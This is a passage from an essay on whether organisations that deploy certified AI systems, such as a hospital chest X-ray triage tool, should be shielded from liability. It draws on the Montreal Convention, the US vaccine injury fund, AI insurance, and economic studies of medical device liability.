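On international flights, conformity helps an airline with only part of a claim. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline must pay compensation when an accident on board, or during boarding or leaving, kills or injures a passenger. For the first 151,880 special drawing rights per passenger (an international unit of account, roughly $200,000 in total), the airline can't escape liability by proving that it was careful, even if the aircraft was certified and the crew respected every limit. It can reduce the payment if the passenger was partly to blame.

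Above that amount, the airline avoids liability if it proves that it wasn't negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. If Flight 587 crashed today under the convention, each family could recover its losses up to the limit without a dispute about the rudder. For the rest, the airline would have to defend its pilot training, and could argue that the aircraft's design was the only cause. It could also seek to recover from the manufacturer. The families of the five people killed on the ground would have to rely on ordinary law, because the convention protects only passengers.

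This compromise would suit deployers better than a complete shield. A hospital that had stayed within its envelope would still owe A a basic sum, and its conformity would count only against a larger claim. But the convention's wording would need a change. In *Air France v. Saks* (1985), a passenger lost the hearing in one ear while the cabin pressure system was working normally. The US Supreme Court held that an "accident" under the earlier Warsaw Convention had to be an unexpected or unusual event external to the passenger, so the normal operation of the aircraft didn't count. A hospital could similarly argue that a miss within the permitted 2% was expected, so a law meant to cover residual risk would have to include it explicitly.

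### A fund beside a bar on claims

The American vaccine scheme protects manufacturers and uses a tax to pay injured people. Congress created it in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. The tax is 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, and it goes into a fund. Anyone who believes a covered vaccine injured them must first file a claim with a special federal court. If the injury is on an official table and began within the listed time, the court presumes the vaccine caused it, and the claimant doesn't have to prove fault. The fund pays for medical care, lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It can also pay the lawyers of a claimant who loses.

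A claimant who rejects the result can still sue, but only on some grounds. Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old in 1992 when she began having seizures after a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Her parents filed a claim in 1995, one month after officials had removed her condition from the vaccine injury table. They lost, although the court awarded $126,800 for lawyers' fees and costs. They then sued the manufacturer, arguing that a safer design had been available.

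In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to two that the 1986 act bars all design defect claims against vaccine manufacturers. Justice Scalia reasoned that the act makes exceptions to the manufacturers' protection for improper preparation and inadequate warnings but not for design. Justice Sotomayor thought Congress had meant to protect manufacturers only if a safer design could not have avoided the side effect. She warned that the ruling left nobody to ensure that manufacturers improved their designs as science advanced. Scalia answered that federal agencies already monitor vaccines and can withdraw them.

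The fund has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988, so most people with a recognised injury are probably better off than under *Riegel*, where a barred claim left the patient with nothing. But the bar also applies to people whose injuries the fund does not accept. Hannah's family could not sue over the design, and the fund paid only their lawyers' fees. A legislature that copied the scheme could avoid this by barring claims only for injuries that its fund accepts.

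### Insurers and AI certificates

Some insurers have begun to use tests and certificates for AI, though no statute requires it. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems that its own specialists have examined. Armilla, a company that evaluates AI models, launched liability cover with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, has written AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Outside auditors check agents against it, and the results help AIUC decide what to insure and at what price.

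Insurers' reliance on certificates is probably the best use anyone has found for them, because an insurer that trusts a bad one loses its own money. Under Ohio's bill, the patient would bear that loss. But nobody yet knows how well these certificates predict claims, since insurers have had few claims to compare them with.

Armilla's cover is meant for systems that perform worse than they did when Armilla tested them. Such a policy could pay out if the triage system's miss rate rose from 2% to 5%. But A was injured while the miss rate was at the permitted level, so the hospital would need ordinary liability insurance to cover the injury. Because that insurance pays only what the hospital legally owes, a law that released the hospital would also release its insurer, and A would get nothing.

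Cover for AI isn't compulsory either. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced wording that lets them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A bank that deploys a letter-drafting agent may discover the exclusion only after a customer sues.

### What a transfer would need

Motor insurance is a convenient starting point for Britain because drivers must already buy it and a number plate identifies the insurer. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, an industry body, compensates victims of uninsured drivers, and the government is working with it to cover uninsured self-driving vehicles. None of this exists for the triage system. A might not even know that software had sorted the X-ray, let alone who made the software. A register like the British one would identify the company responsible, but the law would also have to require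 insurance or a fund, since a small provider may be bankrupt by the time A sues.

The cost need not be high. Eight misses a year, with an average loss of $50,000, cost the hospital's patients $400,000. Spread over 50,000 chest X-rays, that is $8 per X-ray, plus administration. The charge should rise with the number of misses, or the provider and the hospital would have little reason to reduce them.

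The limits also have to be clear so that it can be settled afterwards who bears the cost, but the patient's payment should not depend on the answer. B, the 15-year-old, was outside the envelope. If the fund covered only conforming use, B would have to sue the hospital while the fund and the hospital argued about the date of birth. The British rule for tampering is better, because the fund would pay B first and then recover from the hospital if its software had accepted a child. To recover the money, the fund would need the hospital's records and the provider's version history, so both would have to keep them and hand them over as a condition of taking part.

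Deciding which injuries qualify would be harder than it is for car crashes. A crash is obvious, but a collapsed lung may be missed and found later by someone else. Because the patient was already ill, they would still have to show how much of the harm came from the delay. A table like the one for vaccines could help, for instance by presuming that the delay caused certain complications if a radiologist first read the X-ray more than 24 hours late. Some patients would then be compensated for harm that would have happened anyway, and others, like Hannah Bruesewitz, would narrowly fall outside the definition.

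## What a shield does to safety: theory and evidence

A fund or a compulsory insurer can pay injured patients without holding the deployer liable, but the deployer still needs a reason to be careful. Since the 1980s, economists have studied this problem by comparing safety rules, which apply before anyone is hurt, with liability, which applies afterwards. A shield removes part of the deployer's liability in return for compliance with safety rules.

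### Why economists usually want both tools

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

A public authority can compare the triage system's misses across 50 hospitals, which no single hospital can do, but it doesn't know who is on duty on Friday night or what the radiologists have been complaining about. Liability leaves decisions that depend on such details to the hospital, but it works only if the hospital expects to pay damages. A small clinic might go bankrupt before paying them. Patients may never connect a late diagnosis with software they had not heard of, and if a bank's agent overcharges 10,000 customers by $20 each, probably none of them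 will sue.

Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), concludes that neither regulation nor liability is always better, and that using both is generally best. Regulation alone falls short because the regulator lacks perfect information, and liability alone because some injurers escape suit or can't pay in full.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) identified another weakness of negligence law: people often can't tell in advance how much care a court will demand. They showed that a regulatory minimum can correct the resulting mistakes, and that the regulator should set the minimum lower when liability also applies than when it doesn't. If the authority chose 2% for an existing certificate expecting the courts to deal with everything else, 2% is too lax once that certificate becomes a shield against liability.

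### A precaution that assessors can check and one that they can't

Suppose the triage system, used without special precautions, leads to 12 injuries a year at an average loss of $50,000. Two precautions are available. Software that blocks X-rays from untested scanners costs $40,000 a year and prevents four injuries. Assessors can easily verify that it is switched on, so the certificate requires it. The other precaution is a same-day recheck of any patient with sudden chest pain whose X-ray the system marked as normal. It costs $80,000 a year in radiologists' time and prevents four more injuries. An assessor who visits once a year can't see whether the rechecks happen on busy nights, so the certificate leaves them out.

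Each precaution prevents $200,000 of harm, so both are worth taking. But the hospital compares the cost of a precaution with how much it reduces the hospital's own expected payments. If the hospital pays a share *s* of all losses, the recheck saves it *s* × $200,000, which is more than the recheck's $80,000 cost only when *s* is above 40%.

| Rule for a certified hospital | Share of losses it pays | Does it recheck? | Injuries a year | Hospital's cost, precautions included | Loss left with patients |
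|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 100% | Yes | 4 | $320,000 | $0 |
| Presumption that patients often rebut | 50% | Yes | 4 | $220,000 | $100,000 |
| Presumption that patients seldom rebut | 20% | No | 8 | $120,000 | $320,000 |
| Immunity | 0% | No | 8 | $40,000 | $400,000 |

Immunity saves the hospital $80,000 on rechecks but leads to four more patient injuries, so the total cost of accidents and precautions rises from $320,000 to $440,000. The presumption doesn't reduce safety unless it pushes the hospital's share below 40%, at which point it reduces safety as much as immunity does. California's abandoned presumption, which any contrary evidence would have rebutted, probably belongs in the second row. Ohio's bill belongs near the bottom because ordinary carelessness would not rebut its presumption.

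The table assumes that a liable hospital pays a share of every loss. Under a negligence rule, a hospital that rechecked would owe nothing for the four remaining injuries, and those patients would bear the $200,000 loss. The 40% threshold would stay the same if courts awarded damages only for the injuries that a recheck would have prevented.

The certificate can also improve safety. A clinic with only $30,000 to lose would buy neither precaution under any liability rule, because bankruptcy is cheaper than the scanner block. It would buy one only if required to. A shield would reduce safety little for such a clinic, since liability hardly influenced it anyway.

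### Two models that seem to disagree

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) presents a formal model of a medical device maker that gives the same result as the bottom row. In the model, a firm that approval protects from lawsuits does exactly as much for safety as the regulator requires, because doing more earns it nothing. A firm that can be sued keeps spending on safety until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected damages. Removing both the regulator and the shield can therefore make products safer if the regulator was requiring too little.

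Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion with similar tools. In their model, a firm also chooses the safety level that balances extra production costs against lower damages, but a regulator sets a minimum. If that minimum is above the level the firm would have chosen under the threat of lawsuits alone, the firm supplies exactly the minimum whether or not patients can sue. Liability then raises prices without making the product safer, and some people who would benefit from the product go without it.

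The two models differ mainly over whether the regulator's minimum is above or below the level of safety that liability would achieve. In the hospital's case, the minimum for the scanner block is above that level, so liability adds little. The regulator sets no minimum for the recheck, where liability is the only pressure. Philipson and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their chapter that where liability promotes a kind of safety that the regulator doesn't, removing liability will still lower prices but may also reduce safety.

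So the argument depends on how much of the care that matters is outside the standard. That may be little for a vaccine, which is made in a factory to a fixed recipe that regulators have examined, but it is probably a lot for a hospital that runs software on its own scanners with its own staff.

### What happened after *Riegel*

After the ruling in *Riegel* protected makers of fully approved devices, approvals in high-risk product categories rose relative to those in low-risk ones, according to Gentry and McMichael's *Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020). Firms evidently valued the shield most where they had most to fear from juries. This gives some support to AI certificates, because it suggests that companies will go through a demanding review to get protection. The study doesn't show whether the extra devices were good for patients.

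They also found that doctors changed how they treated patients with medical devices after the ruling, which is consistent with liability moving from the manufacturer to the doctor. If a legislature shielded only the triage system's provider, one would expect liability to move to the hospital in the same way. The hospital might then supervise the system better or give up a useful tool.

### Devices that lost their protection

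In the later version of *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied the reverse change, following 56 device types, such as ventilator tubing, that the FDA moved from the middle risk class to the lowest. Their makers no longer needed FDA clearance before sale, but they also lost the legal defence that came with it. Rogers compared each type with the most similar types that the FDA had never moved, matching them on their record over the five years before the move.

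Hospitalisations linked to the devices fell by 61–71% relative to what the comparison predicted. Deaths seem to have fallen by 40–70%, but that figure is much less certain because there had been only about one death every five years per device type. The chance that a device type had at least one patent emphasising safety in a given year roughly doubled.

Two changes happened at once, so the improvement might have come from new competitors or cheaper innovation. Rogers credits the threat of lawsuits for two reasons. The gains were concentrated among large firms, which have assets to lose, while small firms can escape big awards through bankruptcy. And safety did not improve when the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, when clearance no longer protected them from suits. Similarly, twelve device types moved from the top class to the middle one and kept their protection, and their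 serious adverse events did not fall. Hospitalisations may even have risen.

This explanation depends on the lost shield having been large, but the Supreme Court had already held in *Lohr*, in 1996, that clearance doesn't bar design claims, and the 56 device types moved after that. Rogers replies that many cleared devices still had substantial protection in the 1990s. That may be true, but it makes the size of the lost shield hard to measure. The FDA also chose the 56 because they had caused few injuries, so the results are weak evidence about dangerous products.

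The age of a device type also matters. Rogers estimates that lighter review becomes safe only about 30 years after a device type is introduced for moves out of the top class, and 63 years for moves out of the middle one. When device types were moved earlier, the share of reported events that were serious tended to rise. People discover how a product fails by using it, so testing before sale is more useful while they are still learning. An AI agent that books payments is at most a few years old, so on this evidence it needs both testing before sale and the threat of a lawsuit.

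### What lawsuits do to new products

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied the effects of lawsuits on 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020, across 2,089 product categories. They matched the firms' FDA applications to mass litigation, in which one federal judge handles the early stages of many similar cases. The data covered 37 such episodes, with about 215,000 cases against 16 of the firms.

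In a year without litigation, a firm had a 37% chance of filing at least one application in a category that was litigated at some point. During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, that chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. Other firms in the same category cut back about half as much. There was no similar drop in neighbouring categories, the firms' patenting didn't slow, and applications recovered from about the second year after the litigation ended.

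Some of the delay comes from the law of evidence. If a firm redesigns a product while people are suing over the old one, the claimants may use the redesign as evidence that the old one was defective. States differ on whether courts will admit such evidence, so lawyers advise caution. The prospect of a lawsuit can therefore keep a better design from patients for seven years, which is what critics of liability complain about.

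Devices released during and after litigation had fewer reported injuries and deaths, and serious events made up a smaller share of all reports. Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, so a device that sold badly would also look safe in the raw counts. The share of serious events is a better measure, but it could also mislead if doctors kept the new devices away from their sickest patients. The patent records support the view that the devices became safer, because firms shifted towards safety-related inventions while they were being sued and shifted back afterwards.

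### The contrary evidence from vaccines

Philipson and colleagues tested their model on the American vaccine programme, which since 1988 has shielded manufacturers and compensated injured people from a tax. The vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had drawn many lawsuits over its whooping cough component. Between 1988 and 1995 its price before tax fell by 34%. Prices of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccines, which also had high liability costs, fell too, with mumps falling the least, by 22%. The prices of two vaccines that drew few lawsuits held steady or rose, so a general fall in costs is an unlikely explanation.

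To assess safety, they compared adverse event reports for five vaccines introduced before the programme and eight introduced after it. The older vaccines averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 doses and the newer ones 9.3. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the shield had produced more dangerous vaccines.

With only 13 vaccines, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. The reports come from manufacturers, doctors and parents, and nobody checks whether the vaccine caused the event. Newer vaccines might also be safer for reasons unrelated to the law, in which case the shield could have slowed the improvement without reversing it. Philipson and colleagues acknowledge several of the data problems. However, a safer whooping cough vaccine replaced the old one in the 1990s, when manufacturers were already protected, so safer designs don't always depend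 on the threat of a lawsuit.

### How far this carries over to organisations that use AI

Nearly all this evidence is about manufacturers. A manufacturer makes most of its safety decisions once, in the design, which a regulator can inspect, while a deployer makes them every day, in its staffing and its response to complaints, where a regulator sees little. Shavell's theory therefore predicts that liability is more valuable for deployers than for the firms in these studies, but nobody has yet measured this for AI.

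The closest evidence concerns doctors. Galasso and Luo report that their 2017 study found significantly less patenting of medical devices in states that had reduced medical practitioners' liability than in other states. Doctors who fear lawsuits seem to want safer equipment, and manufacturers respond. Similarly, a hospital that could be sued over small collapses would have a reason to ask the triage provider for better figures. If a certificate protected the hospital, the provider would no longer face that pressure.

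The 40% drop in new applications is a poor guide to what a deployer would do, because it followed mass litigation averaging nearly 6,000 cases per episode. A hospital that harms eight patients a year won't face litigation on that scale, though a provider whose model runs in thousands of hospitals might.

Deployers also vary more than the firms in Galasso and Luo's sample. A large hospital or bank has assets and insurance, so it resembles the big firms that improved in Rogers's study. A two-person clinic or a start-up that uses rented models resembles the small firms, which improved less. Rogers suggests requiring firms below a certain size to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer, who would have to pay, has a reason to monitor them.

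Finally, the threat of a suit depends on patients finding out about the harm. The FDA usually publishes the adverse event reports it receives, but from 1999 to 2019 it let some manufacturers file summaries that it kept out of the public database. These covered 5.8 million reports in about 100 product categories. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made litigation more likely and that hidden ones had no effect. No comparable public record exists for most AI harms, so a hospital may already be paying for well under 40% of them. If so, a shield would remove less deterrence than the table suggests, but only because hospitals face little deterrence now.

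### Fair notice and double regulation

Supporters of a shield say it is unfair to let a jury invent a new rule after an injury when the hospital followed the rules it was given. This is a good argument about anything the rules address. If the authority set the 2% limit and the hospital stayed within it, a patient who argues that the limit should have been 1% is asking the hospital to have known better than the authority.

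But the hospital whose own radiologists had complained for months can't say it lacked notice. English employers who relied on the official noise limit were protected only until they knew more about the risk than the limit reflected, and that seems a fair rule for AI as well. If only actual knowledge removed the protection, though, a hospital that never counted its misses would keep it, much as it would under Ohio's bill. If "should have known" is enough, some of the uncertainty comes back, and the hospital needs a lawyer's opinion on how much counting is enough. A written duty to count and report misses would also give the hospital notice of how much counting is required.

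A related complaint, about double regulation, concerns cost. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, argues that many lawsuits demand a stronger warning on a drug label when the FDA had already considered that risk and chosen the wording. A jury then repeats the FDA's work but, as Justice Scalia complained in *Riegel*, sees only the patients whom the product injured. Philipson and colleagues add that juries spend other people's money and don't weigh how an award affects future research.

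The argument depends on the quality of the first review. It applies to risks that officials weighed, but not to the weekend delay, which no official considered. It is also an argument against a court choosing a different standard of care, and paying patient A from a fund for one of the eight accepted misses would not second-guess the officials.

### Deterring a safer technology

The best argument for a shield is that liability may discourage a technology that saves lives. Suppose that without the triage system, radiologists read X-rays in order of arrival and delays injure 20 patients a year. Hardly any of them sue, since nobody did anything unusual. With the system and both precautions, four are injured. A hospital liable for all the system's misses pays $320,000 a year if it uses the system and almost nothing if it doesn't. It may therefore switch the system off, and 16 more patients a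 year would be injured.

Some evidence suggests that courts lean this way. Galasso and Luo cite an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi in which judges preferred older products with familiar hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. Galasso and Luo also studied the lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied material to a jaw-implant maker that went bankrupt. Large suppliers withdrew from the market for implant materials, and innovation in other implants fell sharply. DuPont's likely damages were far larger than its profit on the material. A company that supplies a general-purpose model cheaply to hospitals could make the same calculation.

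Immunity would cut the hospital's bill to $40,000, and with eight injuries instead of 20, a shield would be better than no system. Under negligence, though, a hospital that took both precautions would pay $120,000 and owe nothing for the remaining four injuries. Immunity would save it $80,000, the price of the recheck. Over-deterrence therefore justifies immunity only if that $80,000, or the fear that a jury will misjudge a careful hospital, stops hospitals from adopting the system. Galasso and Luo's results are evidence against a widespread chilling effect, since the slowdown was confined to the products that people were suing over.

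### Standards that stop moving

Critics of shields reply that a protected deployer has no reason to do better than its certificate. Suppose new software could do the chest-pain recheck for $20,000. A hospital that pays even 15% of its losses would buy it, because it would save $30,000. An immune hospital would save nothing, so it would wait until the authority rewrote the certificate. Aviation authorities took about two decades to make that kind of change for rudder reversals.

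Expiry dates and regular reviews would help, and a legislature that wants a shield should insist on them. Supporters can point out that lawsuits also discourage design changes, as the device firms' delayed applications showed. A simpler remedy than a shield is to stop claimants from using a later improvement as proof of an earlier defect. That rule would also let the hospital start rechecking the day after A's injury without its lawyers worrying about how that would look.

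### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits also uncover information. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs recovered a crash file that Tesla had told them it couldn't find. If a judge dismisses the claim because the system held a certificate, nobody obtains the hospital's complaint log, and the authority renews the certificate without knowing about the small collapses.

Lawsuits are a patchy source of safety data, though. Mass litigation arose in only 28 of the 2,089 device categories in Galasso and Luo's study, and almost every episode ended in some kind of settlement. A public register of incidents, with a duty to report, would cover far more systems for less money, and supporters of a shield could offer one in exchange. But a register depends on what deployers choose to notice. The FDA's figures include reports that manufacturers and hospitals must file, yet the agency kept millions of reports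 out of public view for 20 years. A register also can't replace a patient's lawyer, who has a motive to look for incidents nobody reported.

### The accepted misses

The last objection would hold even if a shield had no effect on safety. Society accepts the 2% because the system helps patients as a group, but eight of those patients are harmed. They did not agree to this, and most never knew that software had sorted their X-rays. Supporters can answer that medicine always leaves some patients worse off through nobody's fault, and that the law doesn't compensate people when a careful surgeon's operation fails.

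The comparison with surgery is imperfect, because surgeons normally explain the risk and patients choose. The better answer is that liability is an expensive form of insurance, which everybody pays for through higher prices. Philipson and colleagues cite an estimate that before the vaccine fund existed, manufacturers spent $7 to $22 on legal and administrative costs for every dollar that reached an injured person. The fund paid lawyers about six cents per dollar of compensation, though that figure leaves out the fund's own running costs.

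Those numbers are a reason to pay patient A without a lawsuit, but they don't justify paying A nothing. A's claim is stronger the more confidently the hospital says that misses like A's were expected.
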